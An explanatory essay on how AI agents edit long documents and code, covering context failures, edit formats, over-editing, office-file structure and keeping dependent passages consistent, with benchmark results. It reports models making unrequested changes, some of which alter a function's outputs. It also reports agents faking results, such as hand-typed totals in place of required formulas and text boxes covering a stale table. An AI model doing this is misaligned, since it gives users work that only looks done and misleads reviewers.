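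The public evidence is harder to interpret for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only one test in its long-context section, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, in runs that used up to the full million tokens. It can evidently do useful work in very long contexts, but the card doesn't break the score down by length, so we can't tell how much the length reduced accuracy. The billing code as a whole falls in the range where models up to mid-2026 lost points, while the 12 selected files take up less than a fifth of the shortest length in the table.

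Shortening a long context won't help much if the misleading documents stay in it. *The First Drop of Ink*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, kept the length fixed and varied the share of documents that were on topic but misleading. Most of the decline in performance came from the first small share. In the billing project, last year's specification could do more harm than a hundred unrelated files. Unrelated files can still do harm, since DELEGATE-52's distractor files were irrelevant rather than misleading and lowered GPT 5.4's scores.

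Nvidia researchers argue that models rarely need their whole context window. Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026) reports that in the researchers' tests, regular summaries and keyword search usually matched the full context's results at a fraction of the cost.

### Four ways a crowded context misleads

In *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, Breunig (2025) distinguishes four failures: poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash. They have different causes, so clearing out old files will fix only some of them.

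Poisoning occurred with the billing service's late fee, when the agent based refund code and a handbook example on an early mistake. In his October 2026 talk, Breunig illustrates it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent many hours in *Pokémon* looking for tea to get past a guard. The guard accepts tea in the 2004 remake, but in the original 1996 game the player gives him lemonade.

Distraction occurs when the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily. Once Gemini's context in the game grew well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat earlier actions instead of forming new plans. An agent that has spent thirty turns adding fields to invoice forms might build a refund screen as another form, even if a single button would do.

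Confusion comes from unneeded material in the context. Breunig cites a small model that failed a task when its prompt described 46 tools and succeeded when it described 19, although both prompts fit easily in its context window. An agent editing an invoice for German customers may add a line for sales tax if a file of American tax rules is in its context.

A clash is a contradiction between two things in the context. Researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce took complete test prompts and split them across several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models had tried to answer before they had all the facts, and those attempts stayed in the conversation and influenced the final answer. The same can happen when people develop a request over several messages. If the product manager asks for a 14-day term and adds two messages later that existing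 customers keep 30 days, the agent still has its first version, which lacks the exception, in the context when it writes the second.

The talk keeps all four failures but puts more emphasis on material that the software adds automatically. Breunig now describes clash as a conflict among tool calls, skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of task) and other information in the harness. He also turns off the memory feature in ChatGPT and Claude because it mixes notes about his work with notes about a project with his son. He argues that model makers create new problems of this kind as they pursue new capabilities, and that giving clear and consistent instructions will stay hard however good models become. A team that selects its files carefully should therefore also read the instructions and stored notes that its harness adds to them.

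### Old copies of an edited file

Editing puts conflicting text in the context even when nobody gives a contradictory instruction. Suppose the agent opens the late-fee file at turn 3 and changes one function at turn 9. The harness leaves earlier material in place, so the context now holds two versions of the function and no complete copy of the current file. To work out what the file contains, the model has to combine the old text with the edit. After six edits, it has to combine seven pieces in the right order.

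If the agent reopens the file at turn 12, it gets a correct copy, but the old copy is still in context and differs by only a few lines. Choosing between them resembles the task in MRCR v2, where the model has to pick one of several near-identical items.

If the model picks the old version, the result depends on how it makes the next edit. A tool that replaces an exact passage will report an error if the passage no longer exists, and the model can then reopen the file. If the model instead rewrites the whole file from the old copy, it silently undoes the change from turn 9. The model can also damage another file, for instance by writing refund code that calls the late-fee function in its old form.

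The simplest remedy is to read the file again just before editing it. Rereading 400 lines costs about 3 cents on Fable 5.2 and puts the current text close to the new request. Anthropic also suggests having edit tools check whether a file has changed since the model last read it. This mainly protects changes people made on disk, and it doesn't remove the old copy from the context.

Harnesses can keep some material out of the model's context from the start. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output with code so that only the useful part entered the context. The model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. A harness can also have a second agent search in its own context and return only the relevant file names and lines. O'Reilly's *AI Superstream* lists this technique, called context quarantine, among the remedies that Breunig teaches.

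The harness can clear old tool results from the context, including files the agent read earlier, and leave the rest of the conversation in place. Unlike compaction, this doesn't require a summary. The agent can reopen a file if it needs it again.

Clearing old results makes the next call more expensive, because the discount no longer applies to anything after the deleted text. If the conversation is 200,000 tokens long and the harness removes the late-fee file from near the beginning, the input for the next call costs about $1.57 instead of $0.16. Clearing many old results at once between tasks is cheaper than removing each copy as soon as an edit supersedes it.

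## Making one change without damaging the rest

Once an agent has read the right lines, it has to write its change in a format that the harness can apply to the file. Formats differ in how much existing text the model has to retype, and the model may introduce small, unintended changes into any line it retypes.

Take the billing service's late-fee mistake, a fee charged on the amount including tax. The faulty function is in the middle of a 400-line file:

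```python
def late_fee(invoice):
    if invoice.days_overdue <= 0:
        return 0
    return round(invoice.total * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
```

To correct it, `invoice.total` has to become `invoice.subtotal`.

### One fix in three formats

In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes out all 400 lines, about 4,000 tokens, and the harness saves them over the old file.

```
[lines 1 to 211, retyped]
def late_fee(invoice):
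    if invoice.days_overdue <= 0:
        return 0
    return round(invoice.subtotal * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
[lines 216 to 400, retyped]
```

The typical failure is dropping a line that has nothing to do with the requested change. For example, if another function in the file loses the check that exempts disputed invoices from late fees, the program still runs, but it starts charging those customers late fees. Some models also replace unchanged code with a comment such as "rest of the code unchanged", which *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls lazy coding. A harness that saves this output deletes the code that the comment replaced.

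In a search-and-replace edit, the model quotes the text to find and gives the text to put in its place.

```
file: late_fees.py
old:  return round(invoice.total * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
new:  return round(invoice.subtotal * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
```

The model doesn't rewrite the other 399 lines, but the text it quotes has to match the file exactly. The quoted text will match nothing if the model misquotes the line or works from an outdated view of the file, and it will match twice if the function that previews the fee in reminder emails contains the same line. *AT-AT* (2026), a paper on tuning agents' tools automatically, reports that the edit tool in the coding agent OpenCode returns an error in both cases. An agent doesn't always recover from such an error. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that "text not found" errors were especially common in runs that failed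 to solve the task.

A single match can also be the wrong one. Suppose the developer has already corrected the line by hand, but the agent is working from an older copy and asks the tool to replace `total * LATE_FEE_RATE` with `subtotal * LATE_FEE_RATE`. The old text occurs once, inside the developer's correction, so the edit succeeds and produces `invoice.subsubtotal`. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that such accidents become much rarer when the harness requires the old text to include whole lines or more surrounding context.

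A diff, or patch, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. The most common kind, the unified diff, also gives line numbers:

```
@@ -212,4 +212,4 @@
 def late_fee(invoice):
     if invoice.days_overdue <= 0:
         return 0
-    return round(invoice.total * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
+    return round(invoice.subtotal * LATE_FEE_RATE, 2)
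```

The first line means that the change covers four lines starting at line 212, in both the old and the new version. Some patching programs find the lines to change by their text, and others by line number. If the model's line numbers are one too low, a program that relies on them will overwrite `return 0` and leave the faulty line in place.

Cheng and colleagues saw two kinds of failure when they trained small models to write diffs. Patches located by line number almost always applied, but a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, then found extensive damage. Patches located by text failed to apply more often, because the quoted lines matched more than one place. A patch that fails to apply is safer than one that damages the code, because it leaves the file unchanged and produces an error message.

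### How the risk grows with the amount of retyping

Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.99999, and that slips are independent of one another. The chance of at least one slip in n tokens is then

1 − 0.99999ⁿ

The chance of at least one slip is 0.1% for a 100-token patch, about 4% for the 400-line file, and 26% for a 30,000-token document, which is slightly shorter than the billing handbook. After ten full rewrites of a document that long, the chance is 95%, compared with 1% after ten small patches.

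Real errors cluster. In DELEGATE-52, a few large failures caused most of the loss. At the assumed rate, a rewrite of 30,000 tokens contains 0.3 slips on average. If slips came in bursts of ten, the average would be the same, but only about 3% of rewrites would contain any, and each of those would have ten or more. A team could then see dozens of rewrites succeed and conclude that the method was safe.

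### Anchored lines, syntax trees and scripts

Three other formats reduce the amount of retyping further, or make it easier to detect a stale view.

A line-anchored edit identifies each line by a short label. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the security researcher Can Bölük describes a harness that prefixes every line the model reads with a number and a two- or three-character code calculated from the line's content. To fix the late fee, the model might ask to replace line `215:a3` and write only the new line. If the developer has changed that line since the model read it, its code will probably no longer match, and the harness will reject the edit.

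GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. According to Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), every patch must give a file, a line number and at least one existing line to delete. To insert text, the model deletes a neighbouring line and adds it back along with the new ones. In preliminary experiments, this requirement reduced the number of edits that were placed one line off.

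A syntax-tree edit refers to a part of the program by name. The harness parses the code into a tree of classes, functions and statements, and the model calls it to replace, remove or insert one of them. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model refer to `late_fees.py::late_fee` wherever the function is in the file. To delete a 44-line function, the model writes about two lines, whereas search-and-replace would require it to quote all 44. The tool also rejects any edit that would leave the code with invalid syntax.

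On 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, this interface raised the success rate of the stronger models by 1.2 to 5 percentage points. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, gained 20.8 points, mainly because the share of its runs that produced no patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%. The syntax check wouldn't have caught the late-fee mistake, because `invoice.total` and `invoice.subtotal` are both valid syntax. A handbook has no functions to name, but a tool could refer to its sections by heading.

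The last option is for the model to write a script, a short program that makes the change. Scripts suit jobs that move a lot of text, such as splitting the specification into one file per billing stage, because they copy every clause exactly. But a careless script can damage the whole project at once. For example, replacing "30" with "14" throughout the billing service will change the payment term, but it will also shorten the 30-second timeouts and narrow the 30-pixel margins.

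Newer models use scripts for more of their editing. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026) describes an agent with only two tools, a media viewer and Bash (the program that runs typed commands). The agent completed about as many tasks as it had with separate tools for reading, editing and searching. This is one developer's observation, but it suggests the best models depend less on a dedicated edit tool than earlier ones did.

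### Which format models write most reliably

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested the formats on 1,000 real code changes, mostly in files between 40 and 1,000 lines long. In one task, the model received the old and new versions of a file and had to write the difference in a given format. In another, it received the old version and the edit and had to write the whole new file. The table shows how often the resulting file was exactly right, ignoring blank lines. For the last column, the model received the edit in search-and-replace form.

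| Model | Writes a unified diff | Writes search-and-replace | Writes out the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 23% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% | 54% |

Search-and-replace beat the unified diff for every model except the smallest. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this is because each replacement is independent of the others, while a diff also needs correct line numbers, line counts and ordering.

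Whole-file rewriting looks better in the last column, but its errors are harder to detect. Most of the faulty diffs could not be applied, so a harness would have reported an error, whereas a faulty rewrite is a complete file with a small difference somewhere in it. Claude 4 Sonnet's 3% failure rate is close to what the copying formula gives for a 300-line file, although some of those failures may have come from applying the edit incorrectly rather than from copying. The test did not include files as long as the handbook.

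Earlier benchmarks from the coding agent Aider supported the opposite conclusion about diffs. According to Bölük, they show that a change of format alone, from search-and-replace to unified diffs, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. The older GPT-3.5 often wrote malformed diffs and reached just 19%. Aider's benchmarks used an older model, and the new format was meant to discourage lazy coding, which isn't measured by a test where the model only has to write down a known change.

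Training explains some of these disagreements. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on its own patch format. When Glukhov and colleagues asked the model for a unified diff without describing that format, it used OpenAI's format instead more than half the time. Other companies' models have trouble with OpenAI's format. In Bölük's tests, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed when it had to use the format of OpenAI's Codex.

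Bölük compared this patch format, search-and-replace and his own line codes on 16 models, using 180 small bugs he had introduced into files from the JavaScript library React. Patches did worst for nearly every model, and line codes matched or beat search-and-replace for most of them. nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace*, a smaller test with three models and three programming languages, found no clear winner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 95% of the Python tasks with search-and-replace and 70% with line codes, but did slightly better with line codes in TypeScript.

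In the same test, about 11 of 20 failed replacements quoted text that didn't exist in the file, about eight included line numbers that weren't part of the code, and one differed by a stray space. A more tolerant matching rule would therefore have saved at most one of these edits, while making wrong matches more likely.

For somewhat larger changes, Cheng and colleagues found that a useful compromise is for the model to rewrite only the function it is changing. The 7-billion-parameter model they trained this way solved 57.3% of editing tasks, compared with 57.1% when it rewrote the whole file and 37.7% with line-numbered diffs. The team maintaining the billing service could use search-and-replace for the late fee, rewrite a single function when its logic changes, and use a script to move text between files. Whole-file rewriting is best kept for new or very short files.

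Even with a good edit format, an agent can undo its own good edits. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 attempts in which an agent found the right file but didn't produce a working fix. In 10.6% of them, the agent wrote an edit close to the correct one, then overwrote or corrupted it. In another 29.1%, it edited the file at least three times, and none of those edits survived in the final version.

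### When the model changes too much on purpose

Precise formats prevent accidental changes, but a model can still use them to make changes nobody requested. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan measured this over-editing. They introduced one or two small faults into each of 400 Python functions, which were about ten lines long and had tests. Because they had made the faults themselves, they knew the smallest possible repair, which in half the tasks changed a single word or symbol.

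Their measure, excess distance, compares the model's repair with this minimal one:

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(minimal repair, faulty code)

Here d is the number of words and symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a faulty function has 100 words and symbols, and the minimal repair replaces one of them. The distance for that repair is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same repair but also adds 50 words and symbols, its distance is 51/150, or 0.34, so the excess is 0.33.

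One task required changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both its version and the one-line repair passed all five tests. Someone reviewing GPT-5.4's version has to read 60 new lines, and the test results don't help identify which of them matter.

Every model ran twice, once with a plain request to fix the function and once with the added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the results for five models with reasoning turned on. Excess distance covers only repairs that passed the tests.

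| Model | Repairs that pass, plain request | Excess distance | Repairs that pass, with the clause | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

Across all 50 combinations of model and settings, the clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. On Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the clause and 0.024 with a stricter prompt that allowed at most three changed lines. That limit would be wrong for a change that needs more than three lines.

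An annotator examined 100 repairs with a large excess and found needless edits in about 82% of the clear cases. The other clear cases were reasonable alternative fixes.

The researchers also sorted 530 of the largest successful repairs by what the model added. About 64% contained extra checks or fallbacks, and 63% rewrote the way the function processed its data. The 35% that changed the function's outputs or side effects are the most worrying for consistency. In one case, GPT-5.5 was supposed to repair a function that wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line. It fixed the faults but also changed the file to a single list in another format. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

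Training can teach a model to avoid unnecessary changes. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example repairs, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries many repairs and receives a score for each. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a successful one scored 0.1 minus its excess distance, so a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one.

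The model trained by supervised fine-tuning repaired 93.2% of faults of the kinds used in training, but only 45.8% of new kinds. Its score on a general programming test also fell by 14.9 points. The model trained by reinforcement learning repaired 78.2% of the new kinds with an excess of 0.050, and its general programming score stayed about the same. It had apparently learned to prefer small edits, while the fine-tuned model had mostly learned to reverse particular faults.

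All this evidence comes from short functions with known faults. Nobody has shown that the same instruction works equally well on a contract or a handbook, but trying it adds only a few words to a request. For example, a request to correct a typo in the refund clause could end with "change nothing else in this section".

### Files with hidden structure

Spreadsheets, slides and word-processor files are harder to edit because much of their structure isn't visible on the page. A heading in a Word document carries a style that the table of contents depends on. A total in a spreadsheet may be a formula that other sheets use. A model can break the heading style or the formula and still produce a page that looks right.

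Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DOCOPS*, tested this with 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The tasks range from a single edit to workflows that combine several documents, and a program inspects each finished file for both the requested change and the parts that should have stayed the same. The researchers distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The agent loses track of the document's overall state. It moves the right pages in a PDF, for example, but leaves an outdated page among them.
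- The agent accepts a result that looks plausible without checking how it works. A spreadsheet total contains the correct number, typed in by hand, where the task required a formula. This was the most common kind.
- The agent damages the file's structure while making a local edit. It covers a PowerPoint table with text boxes that look like an updated table, and the real one underneath keeps the old values.

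The second kind is a silent error that appears later. If an agent replaces the formula for a month's late fees with its current value, the spreadsheet stays correct until someone adds an invoice.

Excel tasks had the highest success rate of the four formats when they required a single edit, and the lowest when they required a longer workflow in one file. On the longer workflows, the average success rate across the models and harnesses tested was 5.8% for Excel, compared with 23.3% for PDFs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the close dependencies between parts of a spreadsheet, since a wrong cell reference can affect the rest of the workbook, while a misplaced PDF page affects little else. The average includes many small open models, so it understates what the best agents can do.

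Changing the harness made a large difference even with the same model. The table shows the share of all 210 tasks that each of two models completed. The coding harness was Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The skills were Anthropic's packaged instructions for working with each file type.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed document tools, no command line | 13.8% | 11.9% |
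| Terminus-2, a simple command-line harness | 52.4% | 41.9% |
| Coding harness without skills | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Coding harness with skills | 67.1% | 51.9% |

With a command line, an agent can write a program for an operation that no ready-made tool covers, run it, open the result and correct it. Skills added little for GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with them. The gap between the first row and the others isn't entirely due to the tools, because the agents with fixed tools also had only a small number of steps, while Terminus-2 had up to 200 turns.

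These results are compatible with DELEGATE-52, where basic tools lowered the scores of all four models tested with them, because the two experiments made different comparisons. DELEGATE-52 compared models that had tools with the same models writing out plain text files directly. DocOps compared one set of tools with another and had no condition without tools. A harness can be worse than direct writing for a short text ledger and still be far better than a fixed set of functions for an Excel workbook.

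DocOps also qualifies Laban's advice to build narrow tools for one format. Moving ledger entries with a function is safer than retyping them, but an agent with only such functions can't handle a request that needs something else. The team can provide narrow tools for frequent edits to the spreadsheets and Word files around the billing service, and let the agent write a script for the rest.

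## Carrying a change through to everything that depends on it

An agent can edit one passage correctly and still leave the document or codebase wrong, because another passage depended on the old version. For example, if a contract clause gives customers 45 days to pay and a handbook page gives them a month, each reads well on its own, and a reader can see the error only by comparing them.

### Nine places for one number

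Suppose the product manager asks the agent to raise the company's payment term from 30 days to 45. The term affects nine places in the billing service. The table shows which of them a text search for "30", the existing tests and a careful reader would each find.

| Place | What it contains | Search for "30" | Tests | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Due-date code | `PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS = 30` | Yes | No | Yes |
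| 2. Late-fee code | `days_overdue = invoice_age - 30` | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Reminder code | `OVERDUE_AFTER = 2592000`, in seconds | No | No | Only by dividing by 86,400 |
| 4. Due-date test | An invoice of 3 March must fall due on 2 April | No | Yes | Only by counting the days |
| 5. Reminder email | "thirty days" | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Specification | "within 30 days of the invoice date" | Yes | No | Yes |
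| 7. Handbook, payment page | "within a month" | No | No | Yes |
| 8. Handbook, worked invoice | Dated 3 March, due 2 April | No | No | Only by counting the days |
| 9. Handbook, billing page | "Each invoice falls due around the time the next one arrives" | No | No | Only by remembering that the company bills monthly |

A compiler or type checker, which looks for invalid code before the program runs, finds none of them, because 45 is as valid a number as 30. Renaming `PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS` would help somewhat, since every line that still used the old name would produce an error. But it wouldn't catch the late-fee and reminder code, which use their own copies of the number instead of the name.

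When the agent changes the due-date code, the due-date test fails, but that is the only place the tests reveal. The late-fee tests set the number of overdue days directly, so they keep passing whatever happens to place 2.

An agent that relies on search and tests will update places 1, 2 and 6, see the due-date test fail, and change the expected date to 17 April. All the tests now pass, but five of the nine places are still wrong. The reminder code sends an overdue notice 15 days before the payment is due, and a customer who checks the handbook will conclude that the notice is right.

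Further searches for "thirty", "month" and "2592000" would miss only the worked invoice and the sentence on the billing page. The company bills monthly, so a second invoice will now arrive about two weeks before the first is due, which makes the sentence on the billing page false.

### How many dependent passages models miss

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measures how often models update passages like these. It uses artificial research papers generated from lists of facts, so it records which sentences depend on which fact. Each of its 122 tasks changes one fact, such as reducing the number of documents in a dataset from 215 to 80, and an average of about 16 sentences have to change with it. The table shows how many of these sentences Claude Opus, the best of the five systems tested, updated when it edited the paper directly.

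| How the sentence depends on the fact | Example | Sentences | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number | "215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 | 100% |
| Uses the standard label for it | "medium-scale" | 226 | 99.6% |
| Rewords the label | "of intermediate scope" | 168 | 73% |
| Describes it freely | "spanning a few hundred items" | 274 | 70% |

The five systems scored between 14.8% and 70.5% on the last two kinds combined. The median paper contains four such sentences. If each has an independent 70% chance of being updated, all four will be updated only about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

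An overall score hides this weakness because most dependent sentences only repeat the number. On a version of the test that counted all four kinds, plain find-and-replace scored 75.0% and the models scored 77.3% to 90.4%.

Claude Opus's score on the two difficult kinds fell from 70.5% to 55.5% when it had to write a short plan before editing. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left sentences out, made the model too cautious or used up space in the context, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A team that asks for a list of affected passages should therefore have the agent treat it as a starting point and search again after the edit.

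The papers are artificial, but the pattern is common in real ones. In an audit of 199 recent papers on language models, 37.2% contained descriptions, such as "large-scale", that depended on a number.

Models also mostly err by omission when they edit structured data. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, gave six models a travel plan, invoice or similar record that a person and a model had built up in conversation, and asked for one local change. To succeed, a model had to make every necessary edit and no others. When given both the record and the conversation, the models succeeded in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases, and most errors were missing edits. Without the conversation, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 90.3% to 81.7%, because some dependencies appeared only there.

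In one run reported in *GraphScent* (2026), a coding agent using Gemma 4 31B solved 48.6% of tasks that needed changes to one file and 13.3% of those that needed changes to several. Tasks with several files are also harder in other ways, so missed files explain only part of the gap. Human programmers forget files too. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) found that 49.5% of real incomplete changes had missed a single file.

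The forgotten file may be in a different project. *WideSWE* (2026) examined 1.7 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found that about 6% explicitly mentioned another project in the same software family. In its tests, agents didn't reliably carry a shared requirement through all the affected projects. If the billing team keeps its handbook separately from the code, a search of the code won't cover it.

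### How long contradictions survive

Contradictions are common even in text that many people read and correct. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Their detection tool, CLAIRE, flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these. In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, 54.7% were numerical, and many of those differed by one, such as a date that was a year out.

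CLAIRE works better as an aid to human editors than on its own. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with the search engines and chatbots they would otherwise have used. On its own, given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, it ranks the contradictory one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some false alarms come from facts that refer to different dates. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) describes the same problem in comparing Wikipedia's tables with its sister database, Wikidata. In the billing handbook, a note that invoices sent before January keep the 30-day term would look like a contradiction even though it is correct.

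People reading a long text from start to finish can miss most of its contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. Two professional novelists found 17.1% of them, while an automatic checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini found 55.0%, and 88.4% of the checker's reports were right. The novelists earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so someone looking for one particular fact would probably do better. Still, it is optimistic to assume a careful reader, as the payment-term table does.

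Distance makes contradictions harder to notice. In the stories that models wrote for the same study, a contradictory date or time was on average about 30% of the story's length away from the one it contradicted, which would be 15 pages in a 50-page handbook. Rewriting the text with a model can also introduce new contradictions. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) detected plot holes over 50% more often in model-written summaries of stories than in the human originals, and more than twice as often in stories that models wrote themselves.

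Documentation and code usually stop matching because someone updates one without the other, as *METAMON* (2025) explains. *CASCADE* (2026) gives the example of a function whose documentation wrongly describes it as case-insensitive, probably because a programmer copied the text from a neighbouring function. CASCADE generates tests to expose such mismatches and is designed to avoid false alarms, even if it misses some mismatches as a result. *DocPrism* (2025), which presents another detector, identifies false alarms as the main difficulty, since models flag far too many functions when simply asked whether the documentation matches the code.

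Even when a comment is known to be outdated, a tool may replace it with another wrong one. In an example from *LLMCup* (2025), two tools rewrote a comment to state that a function "returns the list of their names", although the new version returned only true or false.

### Searching by meaning and recording links

The easiest remedy to try, though also the weakest, is to have the agent search for dependent passages by meaning and list them. The wording of the request matters. Asking it to "find every statement that would be false or misleading with a 45-day term" covers the sentence about the next invoice, but "find every mention of the payment term" doesn't.

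Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, developed this kind of search for company policies. One of their collections has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs, too many for a model to compare one by one. Their method narrows them down in four steps:

1. A model adds a sentence to each clause stating what it covers and to whom it applies.
2. The model writes a statement that would contradict the clause, and an embedding search looks for existing clauses that resemble the original clause and the invented statement. This leaves about 31,000 pairs.
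3. A small, cheap model discards the pairs that clearly agree.
4. A model rereads each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each one, since an exception in the next clause often resolves the conflict.

The method scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of contradictions found with the share of reports that are correct. Neither a model given the whole documents nor a standard contradiction classifier scored above 0.34. The researchers had written many of the contradictions themselves, but the method also found five genuine ones in the published rules of a university and a US federal agency.

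The billing team can use the second step. After the change, the agent searches for passages close in meaning to "customers have 30 days to pay", because any passage that wasn't updated would still contain that claim.

It also helps to have a model write several versions of a change and then choose the best one. Kikuta found that this raised the share of fully correct results by 3.3 to 12.5 points, with five calls to the model in total. Keeping only the edits that appeared in every version made the results at least 13 points worse, because it discarded correct edits that appeared in only some versions.

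For code, a program can suggest places to check after an edit. *GitCF* (2026) recommends files based on which files changed together in the past, so it needs a project with a long enough history. *GraphScent* instead follows the connections from the edited code. In 11 of 22 unsolved tasks where the agent had missed a file, GraphScent's short list included at least one of the missed files. The study didn't test whether an agent given the list would complete the task.

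Linking dependent passages saves the agent from having to find them again each time. The developer could give the payment term an identifier, such as `TERM-01`, and put it in a hidden comment beside each of the nine places. An ordinary text search for the identifier then finds all of them, including the worked invoice. The agent still has to work out what to write in each place, and the search will miss a tenth place if someone adds it without the identifier.

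A model can also build the links. LEDGER, a system from Microsoft (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), divides a document into sections, paragraphs, tables and figures and links them by explicit references such as "Figure 3", implicit dependencies, containment and similarity of topic. Before an edit, the system retrieves the passages linked to the one being changed. Afterwards, it checks that references still point to something in the document and flags passages that may use outdated terms. Across six models, the average consistency score rose from 57% with the full document in the context to 76% with LEDGER.

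LEDGER looks for implicit dependencies by prompting a model to check whether removing one passage would leave the other incomplete or ambiguous. The sentence about the next invoice would probably not count as dependent, because it makes sense without the payment clause. LEDGER also limits the comparison to five to ten nearby passages, so it might record a dependency on a distant page only if the two passages share a topic.

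### Storing the value once

Storing the payment term in one place and deriving the other values from it is more reliable. The late-fee code reads `PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS`, the reminder code multiplies it by 86,400, and the email template inserts it. A program that assembles the specification and handbook inserts it in both and calculates the due date on the worked invoice. A single edit then updates seven of the nine places.

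The due-date test should keep its fixed date. If it calculated the expected date from the payment-term setting, it would pass with any term, including a mistyped 450 days. When the test fails after a deliberate change, the developer has to confirm the new date by hand.

The sentence about the next invoice can't be generated from a number, but the team can protect it with an invariant, a condition that must hold after every edit. If the term exceeds 31 days, the program that assembles the handbook could stop with an error and name the page that needs rewriting.

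Storing the value once also has risks. A wrong value reaches every page, and because every page shows the same value, a search for contradictions won't find it. The team also has to separate numbers that are equal only by coincidence. If the refund period and the payment term are both 30 days, each needs its own setting, or extending the payment term will extend the refund period too. And an agent can break the link to the stored value by typing "45" over the inserted one, as agents in the DocOps tests typed totals over spreadsheet formulas.

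*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for protecting stored values from bad edits. Several agents share one structured record, but none can write to it directly. Instead, an agent proposes a patch, and an ordinary program applies it to a copy of the record. The program checks that the patch has the right format, that the agent is allowed to change those fields, and that the result satisfies the record's rules. It then saves the whole patch or none of it. If a change to the payment term fails on the late-fee setting, the due-date setting also stays unchanged. A patch can also require that a field still has the value the agent last read, which guards against edits based on outdated values.

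In a test with 200 deliberate faults of each kind, PatchBoard let through no malformed patches or unauthorised writes, while a shared record without these checks on each patch let through 23% of the malformed patches and 52% of the unauthorised writes. But PatchBoard accepted 43% of false claims, because a false claim, such as 54 days instead of 45, can have a valid format.

### An editor that derives the consequences

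In the strongest arrangement, the editing program works out what else has to change. In *Cassette-Editor*, Zeng and Zhong (2026) built a video editor that works this way and lets people and agents edit the same project. Video is a demanding case because its parts depend closely on one another. Shortening one clip makes every later clip start earlier, and captions have to move with the speech they belong to.

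The model writes only the intended change, and a part of the program called the executor works out the rest. In one video-editing example, the model deletes a clip. The executor then closes the gap by moving the three later clips 60 frames earlier, and removes the dissolve that led into the deleted clip. This works because the project file stores relationships instead of results. It records that a title is attached to frame 15 of a particular clip, and the executor calculates where in the film that is. The same principle applies when a handbook stores the payment term and the due date is calculated from it.

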